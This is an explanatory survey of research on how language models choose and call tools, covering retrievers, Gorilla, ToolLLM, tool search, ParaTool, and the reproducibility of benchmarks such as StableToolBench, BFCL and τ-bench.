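A company that connects its agent to a few dozen services can end up with hundreds of tools, and public marketplaces list tens of thousands. The schemas of so many tools either don't fit into a prompt or make it very expensive. Developers usually solve this with a retriever, a component that picks a few relevant tools and shows the model only those. Two projects from 2023, Gorilla and ToolLLM, trained small open models to work this way. Newer models have made their scores obsolete, but both projects tested the model with the right tools already in its prompt as well as with a retriever, so their results show whether errors came from the model or the retriever.

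### Gorilla: training with the documentation in the prompt

*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took its tools from Torch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and HuggingFace, three public collections of machine-learning models. A programmer can load a model from these collections with one line of code, such as `torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)`, which loads an image classifier. *Gorilla* counted each such line as one tool and kept 1,645 of them. Choosing the right tool is hard because many do nearly the same job. More than 40, for example, can classify an image.

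The team then built a dataset, APIBench, and trained a model on it:

1. They turned each tool's web page into a record with fixed fields, such as what the tool does, the exact call, its arguments and its measured performance.
2. GPT-4 read each record along with three worked examples and wrote ten requests that the tool could meet. Its instructions told it not to name the tool or hint at it. People wrote only 18 examples in all.
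3. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on the resulting pairs of request and call. One version saw only the request. The other also saw the correct tool's record, after the words "Use this API documentation for reference".

To score a call, a program parses it into a syntax tree, with the function's name at the root and its arguments as branches. It then looks for a matching tree in the catalogue. For the Torch Hub line above, it compares the function, the repository and the model name but ignores `pretrained`, which is optional. A call that matches nothing in the catalogue counts as a hallucination, meaning the model invented the tool. GPT-4, for instance, asked HuggingFace for a model called `your_model_name`. A call to a real but unsuitable tool counts as a wrong choice. The program never runs the code, so a correct score doesn't guarantee that the call would work.

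At test time, the model received a single record from one of three sources. The first was BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The second was GPT-Index, which searched with an OpenAI model. The third was an "oracle" that always supplied the correct record. The table shows the percentage of correct calls.

| Training prompt | Record at test time | Torch Hub | HuggingFace | TensorFlow Hub |
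|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | None | 59.1 | 71.7 | 83.8 |
| Request only | Correct | 54.8 | 45.6 | 82.9 |
| Request only | From BM25 | 37.6 | 11.3 | 34.3 |
| Request and correct record | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request and correct record | Correct | 67.2 | 91.3 | 94.2 |
| Request and correct record | From GPT-Index | 61.8 | 47.5 | 65.0 |
| Request and correct record | From BM25 | 40.3 | 17.0 | 41.9 |

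When the test prompt included the correct record, the model trained with records beat the one trained without them by 11 to 46 points. But the advantage depended on the retriever. On TensorFlow Hub, accuracy fell by 29 points when GPT-Index chose the record and by 52 points when BM25 did. The model would have done better if it had been trained without records and tested without documentation.

The row of zeros helps explain this. A model trained with the record in its prompt learns to copy the call from it, and has nothing to copy when the record is missing. Copying helps when tools change, because the catalogue's maintainers can update the model's calls by editing a record. Patil and colleagues illustrate this with two edited records but don't measure how often it works. But the model also copies from the wrong record when given one. If it always fails in that case, BM25 must have found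 the right record for only about 44% of the TensorFlow Hub requests (41.9/94.2) and 19% of the HuggingFace ones.

The retriever also changed the kind of mistake the model made. On TensorFlow Hub, the model trained on requests alone invented 5% of its calls and chose the wrong tool in 11%. The model that relied on BM25 invented only 3% but chose the wrong tool in 55%. Choosing the wrong tool is worse for reliability, because an invented call fails at once with an error message, while a call to the wrong tool runs and may return something plausible.

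Gorilla's main result was that it beat GPT-4, which got between 18% and 39% of the calls right without documentation. But when every model was given the correct documentation record, GPT-3.5 did about as well as Gorilla with no special training, scoring 95.0% on TensorFlow Hub and 66.3% on Torch Hub. The HuggingFace scores aren't comparable because the other models only had to name the right category of tool. LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning scored 12.6% on TensorFlow Hub when given the correct record, so fine-tuning did bring a small model up to the level of much larger ones, though it didn't solve the problem of finding the record.

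The test is also a poor measure of how well the model handles new tools. The team split pairs of request and call, rather than tools, between training and testing, so most of the tools in the test had probably appeared in training too. The model's score of 83.8% without documentation mainly measures how well it had memorised the catalogue.

### ToolLLM: requests written to fit the tools

Gorilla made one call per request and never saw a result. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, wanted a model that could make several calls to live web services and use what came back. They drew on RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer services such as weather forecasts and sports scores. One service usually contains several functions, and each function counts as a tool here. (Qin and colleagues call the service the tool and its functions APIs.)

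They collected and tested 53,190 functions. After discarding those that didn't work, responded slowly, or returned error messages or raw web pages, they had 16,464 left, or 31%. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) applied a stricter filter to 49,937 functions, half of them from RapidAPI. They tested the functions every week while building their dataset and kept 3,571, or 7%. Most functions listed on a public marketplace are evidently too unreliable to build on.

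ChatGPT then wrote the requests for ToolBench, the ToolLLM dataset. It received the documentation of a few functions and three human-written examples, and had to write requests that needed those functions and list the relevant functions for each request. Randomly chosen services would rarely suit a single request, so for the harder requests, which involved several services, the team drew two to five services from the same RapidAPI category (such as finance) or from the same collection, a narrower grouping by purpose. This produced 87,413 requests for a single service, 84,815 for services in one category and 25,251 for services in one collection.

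The prompt shows how artificial such requests can be. Its example is a user who wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston for the party. These requests started from the tools, whereas real users start from a need and may find that no tool meets it.

Finally, ChatGPT tried to fulfil every request by calling the live services. The team kept the 126,486 successful attempts, about 64%, as training examples. Each example is a solution path, a sequence of thoughts, calls and results that ends in an answer.

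### Searching a tree of decisions

In early trials, ReAct's loop of thought, action and observation failed on too many requests, even with GPT-4. Qin and colleagues attributed this to ReAct following only one line of action. One wrong call can cause errors in every later step or leave the model repeating that call, and the model never tries other lines that might have worked. So they let the model back out of a failed line and try a different one, a method they call a depth-first search-based decision tree.

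In this invented example, a user asks, "If it rains in Lyon on Saturday, which museums are open?" The numbers show the order of the steps.

```text
1  find_city("Lyon")  ->  17: Lyon, Mississippi;  42: Lyon, France
|
+-- 2  forecast(17, "Saturday")  ->  rain
|   +-- 3  open_museums(17, "Saturday")  ->  none found
|       +-- 4  give up
|
+-- 5  forecast(42, "Saturday")  ->  rain
    +-- 6  open_museums(42, "Saturday")  ->  two museums
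        +-- 7  finish with an answer
```

At step 2 the model picks the wrong Lyon, and the mistake doesn't show until step 3. A ReAct agent could still recover, but it would have to notice the error with the whole mistaken path in its context. In the tree search, the model calls a function to give up on that path. The software then returns to an earlier point, here step 1, shows the model the actions it has already tried from there and prompts it to choose a different one. The search ends when the model gives its first answer.

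A textbook version of this search would generate several candidate actions at each step and have the model rank them, which takes roughly $n \log n$ comparisons for $n$ candidates. Qin and colleagues left out the ranking because they found that the first candidate usually ranked highest. If the model never abandons a path, their search is the same as ReAct and needs no more computation.

Going back to an earlier step restores the model's context but does not undo the effects of its tool calls. This is harmless when the agent has only looked up a forecast or a museum listing, but if it sends an email on a branch that it later abandons, the email has still been sent. The method is therefore better suited to tools that retrieve information than to tools that change things.

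A tree search makes more calls than one ReAct run, so the team also ran a comparison in which ReAct could start over until it had used as much compute as the search. The table gives the percentage of requests that ChatGPT completed with each method.

| Method | One service | Same category | Same collection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one run | 37.8 | 40.6 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| ReAct, repeated up to the same cost | 49.4 | 49.4 | 34.6 | 44.5 |
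| Tree search | 58.0 | 70.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 |

Extra attempts account for 9.2 of the 28.5 points that the search gained over a single run. The other 19.3 points seem to come from backing up partway and trying something different, though the scoring rules may also have contributed.

### ToolEval: a model as the judge

The team could not write a fixed answer key. The services return different data from day to day, and many sequences of calls can satisfy one request. Their evaluator, ToolEval, asks ChatGPT to judge instead. It produces two numbers:

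- The pass rate is the share of requests that a system completes within a limited budget of calls.
- The win rate shows how often the judge prefers a system's solution path to the one that ChatGPT produced with ReAct, with a tie counting as half a win. The judge looks at how complete and accurate the answer is, but also at how many potentially useful tools the system tried.

The judge gives at least four verdicts on each case, and the majority decides. Human annotators agreed with 87.1% of its pass verdicts and 80.3% of its preferences. Qin and colleagues note that human experts often disagreed with one another about which path was better, so no judge could have agreed with all of them. Because the judge differs from people on about one pass verdict in eight, a gap of two or three points between systems is weak evidence that one is better.

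A system can also pass without answering the user. Giving up counts as a pass if the system has tried all the tools and none returned anything helpful, but as a failure if it has made only a few calls. The rule is sensible, since an honest refusal is better than a made-up answer, but it favours the tree search, which tries more tools before it stops. Qin and colleagues don't report how many passes were refusals, so it is unclear how much of the 19.3-point advantage reflects better answers.

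ChatGPT also wrote the requests and produced the training paths, so a mistake it makes consistently, such as misreading a certain kind of result, could go unnoticed throughout the process.

### New tools and new catalogues

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on the solution paths and called the result ToolLLaMA. Unlike the Gorilla team, they tested their model on tools it had not seen in training. With the right tools in the prompt and tree search, it passed 57% of new single-service requests for tools it had seen in training, 61% for unseen tools in familiar categories and 62% for tools in new categories. Its pass rate was no lower for unseen tools, so it had apparently learned to read documentation in general. This is the best evidence in either paper that training on one catalogue carries over to another.

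With the search, ToolLLaMA passed 66.7% over all the tests, against 64.8% for ChatGPT, its teacher, and 71.1% for GPT-4. With plain ReAct, it fell well behind both, passing 29.0% against 40.2% for ChatGPT and 57.2% for GPT-4. The small model was much more likely to go wrong on any single path, and the search gave it chances to recover.

For real use, the system also needs a retriever. The team trained one that turns each request and each tool's documentation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranks tools by how similar their embeddings are to the request's. Training pulled the embeddings of requests and relevant tools together and pushed other pairs apart. They scored it with a measure called NDCG, which rewards relevant tools near the top of the list:

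$$\text{NDCG@}k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

Here $\text{rel}_i$ is 1 if the tool in position $i$ is relevant and 0 if not. $Z$ is the highest value the sum could reach, so a perfect ranking scores 1. With $k = 1$, the average is the share of requests for which the top-ranked tool is relevant. That share was 78.0% for the trained retriever, 49.6% for a general-purpose OpenAI embedding model and 18.5% for BM25.

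When ToolLLaMA received the retriever's top five tools instead of the ones ChatGPT had written each request around, its average pass rate barely changed, from 66.7% to 67.3%. Qin and colleagues explain that the retriever sometimes found better tools than the original ones. That is plausible in a catalogue full of near duplicates, but the change ranged from +7.0 to −8.5 points across the six test sets.

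The retriever's task was easy in one respect, because the same process produced its training and test requests. APIBench, which has different tools and requests, was a harder test. The table shows the percentage of correct calls.

| System | Torch Hub | HuggingFace | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA with its own retriever | 51.2 | 16.8 | 40.6 |
| Gorilla with BM25 | 50.0 | 15.7 | 41.9 |
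| ToolLLaMA with the correct record | 85.9 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| Gorilla with the correct record | 93.0 | 89.3 | 94.2 |

ToolLLaMA's skill at reading documentation transferred to this catalogue, which it had never trained on, but its retriever's skill at finding documentation did not. When given the correct record, ToolLLaMA came within eight points of Gorilla on every hub. On HuggingFace, replacing the correct record with the retriever's choices cut the score from 88.8% to 16.8%, about the same as with a keyword search.

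The same table raises a doubt about reproducibility. Patil and colleagues reported 67.2% for Gorilla on Torch Hub when it was given the correct record, but Qin and colleagues report 93.0%. The TensorFlow Hub score is identical in both papers, and neither explains the Torch Hub difference. In the original results, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gorilla all chose the wrong tool for 32% to 33% of the Torch Hub requests, even though they were given the correct record. Because four different models failed at nearly the same rate, the likely cause is the labels or the matching program.

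These scores are all out of date. The models are more than three years old, and results on ToolBench have also shifted as its live services changed.

Training on a catalogue still helps small models. Zhang and Zhu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 15,790 tasks from their own collection and tested it on tasks that involved many unseen tools. Its F1 score, which falls when a model makes wrong choices or omits right ones, rose from 53% to 98% for choosing tools and from 43% to 90% for complete calls, including arguments. On three outside benchmarks, its precision rose by 18 to 26 points for choosing tools but by only 10 to 18 points for complete calls, to between 50% and 76%. Learning to choose tools seems to carry over to new catalogues better than learning to fill in their arguments.

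### Searching for tools on demand

The leading companies now sell models that already know how to call tools, and that can search for a tool by calling another tool. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, an engineering post from November 2025, describes a setup of five MCP servers with 58 tools, whose schemas take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. The most common failures in such setups were choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools had names as similar as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Anthropic's remedy is tool search, and its documentation, *Tool search tool*, states that Claude's choices become markedly worse at 30 to 50 tools.

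The remedy works as follows:

1. The developer supplies all the schemas as before, up to 10,000 of them, but marks most for deferred loading. The company recommends keeping the three to five most used tools always loaded.
2. Claude at first sees only those few tools and a search tool.
3. When it needs something else, it writes a query. In one version this is a pattern such as `get_.*_data`, which matches any name of that form. In the other it is an ordinary phrase, which BM25 compares with the tools' names, descriptions and arguments.
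4. The search returns the three to five best matches, and the software adds their full schemas to the conversation.
5. Claude picks one and calls it.

In Anthropic's example, this reduced the input from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In its internal tests with large tool sets, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The company doesn't describe the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

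BM25 is good enough here, although it greatly worsened Gorilla's results, because Claude uses it differently. Gorilla searched with the user's own words and passed a single record to a model that had learned to copy whatever it received. Claude writes the query itself, can compare several candidates and can search again if none fits, so a miss need not lead to a wrong call. Anthropic doesn't report how often the search misses the right tool.

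OpenAI offers a similar search for GPT-5.4 and later models. In the company's test on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected, the search reduced token use by 47% with no change in accuracy, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so their figures don't conflict. But OpenAI's result, together with the smaller gain for the stronger of the two Claude models, suggests that better models gain less accuracy from tool search and that its lasting benefit is lower cost. Anthropic now turns tool search on by default in its software for building agents.

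A schema can also leave out details the model needs. It can state that a due date is a string, but not whether the service expects "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Adding sample calls to the schemas raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's internal tests. The post recommends combining such examples with tool search, but according to the documentation the two features do not work together, so a developer with a large catalogue has to choose between them.

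### Storing tools in the model's parameters

Another way to shorten the prompt is to teach the model each tool so thoroughly that it needs no documentation. Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTool*, give every tool $i$ its own small set of changes $\Delta\theta_i$ to the model's parameters $\theta$. These changes take the form of LoRA modules, pairs of thin matrices whose product has the size of a full layer of the model but which contain far fewer numbers. At each step $t$, the system adds a weighted mixture of these modules to the model:

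$$\pi_{\theta + \Delta\theta_t}(a_t \mid c_t), \qquad \Delta\theta_t = \sum_i \alpha_{i,t}\, \Delta\theta_i.$$

The context $c_t$ contains the request and the steps so far, but no schemas. A small separate network replaces the retriever. It compares the context with each tool's documentation to compute the weights $\alpha_{i,t}$, which add up to 1.

Training has three stages. First, each module learns its tool from sample calls, once with the documentation in the prompt and once without. Next, the small network learns to predict which tool comes next, with a bonus for spreading its weights across modules. Finally, the modules train together in the mixtures that the network produces. When Yu and colleagues loaded only the module with the highest weight, accuracy dropped by nearly 17% on the hardest group of tasks. Mixing modules thus gives some protection against a wrong pick, and Gorilla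 had no such protection.

The method was tested on StableToolBench, a more repeatable successor to the ToolBench tests. The table shows pass rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation in the prompt | 56.1 | 58.1 |
| Documentation and examples in the prompt | 65.7 | 67.0 |
| ToolLLaMA's method, retrained on these models | 65.4 | 68.3 |
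| One shared module for all tools | 35.2 | 39.3 |
| ParaTool | 69.6 | 76.0 |

ParaTool also needed about 92% less computation per problem than a prompt full of documentation and examples. The single shared module performed poorly, which suggests that knowledge of different tools interferes when some 2,000 tools share the same few parameters.

ParaTool's drawback is its fixed catalogue. Each tool needed about 75 training examples on average, and Yu and colleagues state that the model cannot use a tool that has no module. If a tool changed, its module would keep producing the old call until someone retrained it, whereas with Gorilla or Anthropic's search a developer can edit a line of documentation. The method therefore makes most sense for tools that people use heavily and that seldom change.

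### When the catalogue lacks the tool

ParaTool, Gorilla and ToolLLaMA all learn how to call tools, but they don't learn the tools themselves. Training leaves the tool set $T$ unchanged, and a retriever only changes which of those tools are in the model's context. In Anthropic's tool search, the whole request fails with an error if a search result refers to a tool whose schema was not supplied.

This limit rarely shows in the training data. In both APIBench and ToolBench, a language model wrote the requests to suit existing tools, so a suitable tool was nearly always available. When none of the tools can help, ToolEval counts a refusal as a pass. That is the right standard for a system with a fixed tool set, but the user still gets no answer.

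A model can sometimes combine its tools to do a task that no single tool covers. Anthropic's post also introduces a feature that lets Claude write a short Python script to call several tools and process their results. In its example, a manager asks which team members exceeded their travel budget. No single tool answers that question, so the script fetches everyone's expenses, adds them up and compares the totals with the limits. On complex research tasks, such scripts reduced average token use from 43,588 to 27,297, because the intermediate results never entered the model's context.

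However, the feature doesn't add the script to the tool set, so Claude has to write it again for the next manager who asks, and may make a mistake it avoided the first time.

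## How repeatable results with fixed tools are

People can change a fixed tool set even though the model cannot. When a tool is a web service, its owner can change the program $f_i$ at any time while the schema $s_i$ in the prompt stays the same. The service may shut down, start requiring a password, or return data in a new layout.

A score can also change for reasons unrelated to the service. The model picks its words partly by chance, and where another language model judges the answers, its verdicts vary too. ToolLLaMA, the small model from the ToolLLM project, passed 57% of one set of requests in the original paper but 34% in a later rerun. Anyone who sees such a drop has to check whether the service, the model or the judge caused it.

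### Services that fail

*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated four of ToolLLM's experiments with the original settings, on 200 requests that each involved a single service. "Single path" here means the agent follows one line of action, as in ReAct.

| Method | Original pass rate (%) | Rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, single path | 41.5 | 35.2 |
| ChatGPT, tree search | 54.5 | 53.2 |
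| ToolLLaMA, single path | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| ToolLLaMA, tree search | 57.0 | 34.0 |

To see how many services still worked, the team had GPT-4 Turbo write a test call for every function in ToolBench. Only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. That figure makes the services look worse than they were, because the largest group of failures, 26% of all calls, came from errors in ToolBench's own processing of the documentation. About 15% of the calls could not connect, 6% lacked authorisation, and about 9% failed because a function had disappeared, its parameters had changed, or for other reasons. So roughly 30% of the functions failed probably because of the services themselves.

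Failed services can't easily explain all the results in the table, since ChatGPT with tree search lost one point and ToolLLaMA lost 23. Either ToolLLaMA, the smaller model, handled failures much worse, or something else had also changed.

### A cache and a simulated server

*StableToolBench* puts a virtual server between the agent and the services. When the agent makes a call, the server takes these steps:

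1. It looks in a cache for a stored response to the same function with the same arguments.
2. If it finds none, it calls the real service.
3. If the service fails, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a response from the documentation, with up to five real responses from the cache as examples.
4. The server stores the new response, so the next identical call will get the same result.

The cache held 164,980 responses in February 2024. It covered about 97% of the calls from agents whose earlier runs had helped to fill it, and 76% to 91% of those from agents with newer models. With only the data ToolBench had released, it would have covered about 12%. An agent that phrases its arguments in a new way will therefore often reach the live service or the simulator.

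The virtual server did protect scores from outages. When Guo and colleagues disabled some of the working tools without it, pass rates dropped considerably. When they disabled half of the tools with it running, pass rates changed by no more than two points for any of their eight combinations of model and method.

Simulating the tools makes the benchmark less realistic. The simulator has instructions to leave the error field empty and return rich, practical content, even where the real examples are mostly error messages. A real weather service would reject a request for a town that doesn't exist, but the simulator tends to invent a forecast. The cache keeps some genuine errors, but agents still get little practice recovering from failure, which is a large part of reliability in real use.

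Guo and colleagues showed human annotators pairs of real and simulated responses from 70 functions, and the annotators could not tell them apart very well. This test measures how plausible the simulated responses are. A made-up temperature can look real, so an agent that passes this benchmark has made sensible use of the responses it received, but its answer may still be false.

### The judge's share of the variation

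ToolEval, the original judge, first decides whether a request is solvable with the tools provided, and an unsolvable request counts as a pass. Guo and colleagues ran ChatGPT three times with each method on the same 200 requests:

| | Requests judged unsolvable | Answers judged to solve the request | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | 23, 29, 40 | 19, 16, 20 | 33.0, 31.5, 37.5 |
| Tree search | 68, 59, 54 | 17, 20, 22 | 50.5, 46.5, 55.0 |

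All six runs used the same requests, so the numbers in the first column should be identical. The two methods solved almost the same number of requests. Tree search scored higher mainly because the judge, GPT-3.5, called more requests unsolvable in its runs. ToolLLM's own comparison did not establish how much of tree search's 19-point advantage came from better answers, and this table gives good reason to doubt that the advantage reflects better answers.

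In the new benchmark, three models voted once on which requests were solvable, which left 765 of 1,100. GPT-4 Turbo then judged only the answers in each run. Tree search still scored higher, with 63.0% against 46.6% for ChatGPT, so at least part of its advantage is real.

GPT-4 Turbo is a better judge than GPT-3.5 but not a very good one. On a sample of 50 answers with human labels, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5. ToolLLM had reported 87.1% agreement between its judge and people.

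The paper also contains two sets of scores for the same agents. In February 2024, GPT-4 Turbo with tree search had a pass rate of 73.2% and the older ChatGPT had 68.1%. In May, with a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the order reversed, with pass rates of 60.6% and 63.0%. The change of judge probably caused this, though the cache or the agents' own runs may have differed too. The reported margins of about one point are much smaller than these drops. Guo and colleagues ran each agent once and had the judge mark the same output three times, so the margins don't account for the agent's own randomness or a change of judge.

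### Small changes to the setup

*What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) varied one setting at a time on ToolBench requests. A run succeeded only if the agent used every tool that human experts had marked as needed for the request. The table gives success rates on 200 requests before and after each change.

| Change | GPT-3.5 (%) | DeepSeek-V2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
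| Step limit cut from 10 to 6 | 49.5 → 32.5 | 39.0 → 5.5 |
| Tree search instead of ReAct | 54.0 → 69.5 | 40.0 → 55.0 |
| Temperature cut from 1.0 to 0.2 | 54.0 → 48.0 | – |
| User's request shortened | 54.0 → 49.5 | 40.0 → 38.0 |
| User's request lengthened | 54.0 → 50.5 | 40.0 → 37.0 |
| Tools listed in random order | 54.0 → 51.0 | 40.0 → 32.5 |
| Useless tools added from the same category | 54.0 → 51.0 | 40.0 → 33.0 |
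| Useless tools added from other categories | 54.0 → 47.0 | 40.0 → 37.5 |

With 200 requests, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the smallest changes may be due to chance. But shuffling the order of the tools cut DeepSeek-V2's success rate from 41% to 27% on a second set of 200 requests.

The system prompt had opposite effects on different models. When Huang and colleagues replaced OpenAI's built-in function calling with their own detailed instructions, one version of GPT-3.5 fell from 55% to 40%, while another barely changed. Llama-3-70B rose from 8% to 30% with the same instructions, mostly because it stopped calling tools that didn't exist.

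Newer models are somewhat less fragile. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and separately changed parameter names and data formats. Most models coped well with both, but many did noticeably worse when the team paraphrased the instructions.

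### The Berkeley leaderboard: checking the call itself

Checking only the call that the model writes avoids both unstable services and unreliable judges. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL; Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of the Gorilla project, does this for most of its single-call tests. A program compares the call's syntax tree with a reference, as in Gorilla's own tests, and checks that every argument has one of the accepted values. Since no tool has to run, the method scales to thousands of functions and always gives the same result for the same call. However, it can reject a correct call, for example if the model writes "NYC" and the list of accepted values contains only "New York".

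The leaderboard has grown in four versions:

| Version | What it added | How it checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single and parallel calls to functions that experts selected | Syntax tree; some calls also run |
| 2 | Functions and requests that users contributed | Syntax tree |
| 3 | Conversations with several turns and several calls | State of a simulated system after each turn |
| 4 | Web search, memory and sensitivity to format | Depends on the task |

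Tests that run the calls can depend on outside services. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations*, a guide to running the BFCL benchmark, lists at least four access keys required for the tests that call such services. Version 3 of the benchmark avoids this by using simulated systems, such as a file system and a ticket desk, whose final state a program can compare with the correct one. *LoopTool* (2025), a paper on training models to call tools, counts 1,000 conversations involving these simulated systems among the version's 4,951 test cases.

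Version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) searches the live web through SerpAPI, a commercial service, so its results can drift again. *Close the Loop* (2025), another paper on training tool-calling models, went back to version 3 after every new item in version 4 scored zero. A missing SerpAPI key is one possible cause, because the benchmark's software counts any category that did not run as zero in the summary scores, according to its PyPI page.

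Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single calls but still had trouble with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results. This gap has persisted, though a single overall score hides it. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score close to the maximum on the expert-written single calls and still fail the conversations.

Scores also depend on whether the tester sends the schemas through the provider's built-in function calling or writes them into the prompt as ordinary text. *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (2025) reports that on version 2, GPT-4o scored 74.8% with built-in calling and 78.5% with plain text, while GPT-4o-mini scored 74.7% and 80.3%. Some testers try both and publish the better result, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International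 Open-source LLMs* (2026) does. That is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, but others need to know which mode produced the score to repeat it.

The notation can matter even more. Most schemas use JSON, the format with braces and quotation marks shown earlier. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) rewrote schemas and tool results in TOON, a shorter format that replaces most of the punctuation with indentation and tables. With TOON, Mistral-Small-24B's score on BFCL's expert-written calls fell from 89% to 53%. On a different benchmark, the same change raised the model's score by 13 points, so a developer can't assume that a shorter format is safe or harmful without testing it.

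Chance has little effect on the result of a single call. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times on each of 150 BFCL items at temperature 0. At most four items per model switched between pass and fail. The team then made harmless changes to the user's message, such as removing extra spaces or adding a reminder to use the tools. Average accuracy changed by at most two points, but some items that had passed now failed, and some that had failed now passed.

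Chen and colleagues report that rewording had 11 to 58 times the effect of rerunning. That comparison is misleading because it sets the spread of individual results for rewording against the spread of averages over 150 items for rerunning. Their appendix also gives the rerun spread for individual results. By that measure, rewording had about four times the effect of rerunning for Llama-3.1-8B, less than twice the effect for Gemini 3.5 Flash and about the same effect for Llama-3.3-70B.

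### Getting a task right every time

Results on longer tasks are much less repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, and each of the 15 models often succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. This is probably because an agent reads its own earlier output, so one different word in the first step can lead to a different search, a different result and eventually a different answer.

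One of their two benchmarks was τ-bench, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), which introduced a measure for this problem. The agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer played by another language model, has to follow the company's rules, and has a fixed set of tools for reading and changing a database. *CAST* (2026) reports 15 tools and 115 tasks for the shop, and 13 tools and 50 tasks for the airline. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the correct final state, so the scoring needs no judge.

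The measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If each run succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, pass^k for one task is $p^k$, so the earlier figure of 43% is pass^8 for an agent with $p = 0.9$.

Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, $p^k$, while the similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one does, $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.5$ and $k = 8$, pass@k is 99.6% and pass^k is 0.4%. A programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works may care about pass@k, but a company that refunds customers automatically needs pass^k.

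To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task $n$ times, counts the successes $c$ and works out what share of all possible groups of $k$ runs contains only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on nine of ten runs, and we want to estimate the chance that eight runs would all succeed. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 9/45, or 20%. Computing $0.9^8$ from the observed rate would give 43%. For one task, either figure is little more than a guess, but over many tasks the first method is right on average and the second is too high.

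*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single runs in the shop, but on all eight of eight runs for only 25% of tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been $0.61^8$, or about 2%. The actual figure is much higher because GPT-4o solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Testers therefore have to measure pass^k, the rate of success on all k runs, because they can't predict it from an average success rate.

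Two benchmarks apply the measure to newer models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives each model 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks in business software. *E-Bench* (2026) tests models on changes to live product data, with three attempts per task. The table leaves out figures that its sources do not state in their discussion of the results.

| Benchmark and model | Average run (%) | At least one success (%) | Success every time (%) |
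|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success*, 20 runs: Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 47.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | – | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 86.8 | 22.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | – | 93.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3 | 84.8 | 11.8 |
| *E-Bench*, 3 runs: Kimi-K3 | 73.8 | 87.6 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 83.0 | 57.6 |

GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success rate but second on pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs. Its pass^20 is 80% of its average, while GPT-5.2's is 25% of its own, so Astra's result on a task depends far less on luck. Kimi-K3 solved nearly every task at least once but solved fewer than one in five in all 20 runs.

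The 20-run figures are slightly too high, because *One Success Isn't Reliability* calculates them by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. GPT-5.2 actually succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%.

τ-bench itself has changed too. τ²-bench added telephone support, where, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, the customer can also call tools, and τ³-bench added banking and voice. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses corrected versions of the shop and airline tasks. The corrections matter, because 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors such as a wrong answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those 24, accuracy rose considerably for all models, but consistency did not reliably improve. A wrong answer key makes an agent fail the same way every time, which looks like perfect consistency.

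An agent's own files can also make a result invalid. In December 2025, Princeton removed one agent's scores from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the worked examples in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test.

### What to record

Anyone who wants others to be able to repeat a result with fixed tools should save the following:

- **The model:** its exact version, the version name that the provider returned with each response, and the temperature and other settings.
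- **The full input:** the system prompt and all schemas in their original order and notation, and whether they went through built-in function calling or plain text. For plain text, this includes the program that extracted the calls.
- **The agent's loop:** the step limit, the search method and the rules for retrying failed calls.
- **The tools' behaviour:** every call with its date and complete response, including errors, and the starting state of any database.
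- **The test:** the version of the benchmark, the list of tasks and any corrections to them.
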